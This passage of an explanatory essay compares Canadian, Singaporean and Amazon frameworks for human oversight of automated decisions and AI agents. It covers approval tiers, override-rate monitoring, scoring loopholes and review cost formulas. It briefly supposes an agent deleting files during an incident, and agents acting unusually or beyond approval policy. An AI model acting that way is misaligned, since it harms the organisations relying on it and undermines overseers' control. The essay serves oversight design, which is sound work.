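The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes changes to transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. Human involvement still increases with the impact level, according to the government's May 2026 page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

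The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive even to AI systems that only show an officer a score or a summary before she decides. It excludes software that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

A questionnaire determines the level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and each level covers about a quarter of the scale. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce risk, such as consultations, audit trails and checks on data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

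This deduction can change who makes the final decision. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The 2023 text doesn't require a person to make the final decision at Level II. The department would still need outside experts to examine the system, because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires this at Levels II, III and IV. Good safeguards deserve some credit, but an audit trail or a consultation doesn't correct a wrong refusal as a competent officer might.

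The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is right. This is suitably cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it lets a department lower its score by knowing less about its system. It would be safer to treat missing evidence as a reason for more scrutiny, as the table of conditions does.

Canada's levels apply to whole systems, so an unusual application gets the same level as an ordinary one. If a benefits system is at Level II, the directive doesn't require an officer to review an applicant whose circumstances are new to the system. A department would have to add its own trigger conditions to require that review.

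### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) deals more directly with individual actions. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law, and published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is separate from SAFR, the white paper that Singapore's central bank helped to write.

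IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. The form of approval depends on the task. A reviewer can approve or reject access to a database, but may need to edit a complicated plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require written reasons for approving as well as for rejecting, so that approving isn't easier than rejecting.

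The framework also matches interventions to alerts. Staff can look at a low-priority alert at a scheduled time, whereas a high-priority alert may stop the agent until someone assesses it. A catastrophic malfunction may require the organisation to shut the agent down and switch to a fallback. If the human supervisor is unreachable, or the agent attempts a new kind of action with no approval policy, the system should deny the action.

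IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take, to check that oversight still works. It warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate is worth investigating, but planting errors to see whether people catch them would be a better test.

One of the framework's case studies describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, handles its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests are in the first tier, where the agent acts once the requester confirms its proposal. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. About 30% are in the second tier, where the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which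 include security changes.

It is sensible to include the feasibility of review, because a checkpoint doesn't help if nobody can staff it. But Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the first tier and describes every action there as reversible. If an impostor asks to reset someone else's password, the company can reset it again later, but it can't take back any files the impostor has copied. The impostor would also be the person confirming the agent's proposal. The case study reports savings in licence fees but no error rates, so it doesn't show whether this has happened.

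### Amazon's tiers for agent actions

AWS ranks operations from reading data, to low-risk changes, to operations such as payments that need stricter approval. One reviewer can approve a low-risk change. For payments and similar operations, a company can require several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone call to the supplier.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has slightly different tiers, called autonomous, notify and approve. An automated check first removes actions that violate policy, so reviewers don't spend time on them. The notify tier suits changes that someone can still undo after reading the notification.

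Read literally, the Singaporean and Amazon guidance would both have someone approve every supplier payment, since IMDA counts payments as irreversible actions. With 2,000 payments a day, the company would need about 45 reviewers instead of four. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount, and AWS allows standing approvals for narrowly defined operations. For higher-risk operations, AWS would either rule out standing approvals or have someone reconfirm them at set intervals. It also recommends checking for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjusting the tiers accordingly.

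Canada's method sets minimum controls before a system starts work, while the other two base controls on what an agent is about to do. A public agency could use both, with a level for the whole system and trigger conditions for unusual cases. None of the three frameworks includes a way to calculate whether a particular review prevents more harm than it causes.

### When two responses conflict

Suppose the manufacturer's supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless it receives the 18,400 euros by five o'clock, and a stoppage would cost the factory 2,000 euros. The new account number requires a hold, but nobody at the supplier answers the phone to confirm it. If 5% of such account changes are fraudulent, paying has an expected loss of 920 euros, which is less than the cost of holding. A rule of always applying the strictest response would therefore be expensive here.

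The manufacturer can avoid the choice by sending the money to the old account, which is still in the supplier register. If the invoice is a forgery, the forger gets nothing. If the supplier really has closed that account, the bank should return the money, and the manufacturer can show the supplier that it tried to pay. A smaller or safer action like this is worth looking for before deciding which response takes priority.

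Sometimes no such action exists, so the organisation needs to set an order of priority in advance. A legal prohibition comes first. If the supplier is under sanctions and the account number is new, the system should block the payment, even though a new account number would normally send it to the supervisor. Among lawful responses, the organisation should usually prefer the one it can most easily correct later. A named person must then settle any remaining conflicts before the deadline.

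Standing approvals often conflict with alarms. IMDA describes how Tencent, a Chinese technology company, handles this in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. A developer may have approved a type of command for fetching documentation. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, the system can ask for approval again. The alarm rightly takes priority because the developer approved the earlier command without knowing what the later one would do.

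A restriction on overrides can also conflict with an escalation deadline. If a loan officer wants to reverse a refusal but needs her manager's approval, and the manager doesn't answer, the refusal letter may go out on schedule, so that the approval requirement in effect bans the override. The bank can prevent this by holding the letter as soon as the officer asks for approval, and passing the case to a deputy if the manager misses the deadline.

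Switching off an agent's computer during an incident can destroy evidence, because it may erase the contents of working memory, including the instructions the agent was following. Staff could first withdraw the agent's credentials and cut its network connection, then copy the memory before shutting the computer down. If the agent is deleting files on that computer, staff should switch the computer off at once and accept the loss of evidence.

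Agents can also conflict with each other. In an example from the Singaporean framework, a customer-service agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while another agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a certain amount. The customer may get contradictory answers. The company can avoid this by requiring the customer-service agent to get a decision from the payment system before it promises anything.

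### Where the formula can mislead

The formula needs an error rate, which most organisations can only estimate. Suppose the company checks 500 mismatched payments and finds that the agent was wrong about 20. The estimate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2.3% to 5.7%. With free overrides, a review would then be worth between −$17 and $71, so it could lose money. With restricted overrides, it would be worth between about $6 and $75. The restriction is therefore the safer choice if it affects reviewers as assumed, but the company would have to measure those effects too.

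The inputs also affect each other. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully, so a better agent can lower their catch rate. Fraudsters who learn that a new account number triggers a phone call may try to alter the phone number in the register first. Last year's estimates can therefore be wrong even if the agent hasn't changed.

Some losses, such as the effect of wrongly refusing someone a disability benefit, are hard to express in dollars. An official can still use the formula to find the loss above which a review is worthwhile. With the other values from the mismatched payment, that threshold is $3,630. The official can judge that a wrongful refusal is worse than a $3,630 loss without giving it an exact dollar value.

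An organisation that decides about people should also include the harm to them in L. An insurer saves money when it wrongly denies a claim and the patient doesn't appeal. If it counts only its own losses, L may be zero or negative, in which case the formula will never justify a review. Even when L includes harm to others, small savings on thousands of people could outweigh a serious harm to one person, which is one reason to let legal rights limit the calculation.

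An average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose a lender has the same costs and reviewers as the company in the example. Its model misjudges 1% of 1,800 applicants and 11% of another 200, whose foreign payslips it misreads. At the overall error rate of 2%, each review with free overrides loses $23.80, so the lender reviews nobody. But each review of the 200 applicants with foreign payslips would be worth about $207.

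The lender could make a foreign payslip the trigger for review. That targets the cause of the mistakes more precisely than nationality would, and using nationality could also raise problems under discrimination law. But if reviewers catch half the errors, 5.5% of these applicants still get a wrong decision, compared with 1% of the others. If reviewers find foreign payslips confusing, the gap will be wider. Only a better model or a different way of deciding these cases would close it.

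Errors can also cluster in time. If a faulty update puts 40 wrong account numbers into the supplier register overnight, a reviewer who understands the first mistake can prevent the other 39. The formula greatly undervalues that first review because it treats the next morning's payments as 40 separate cases, each with its own chance of a $5,000 loss. Once she understands the mistake, the reviewer should stop all payments that use the updated entries instead of reviewing them one by one.
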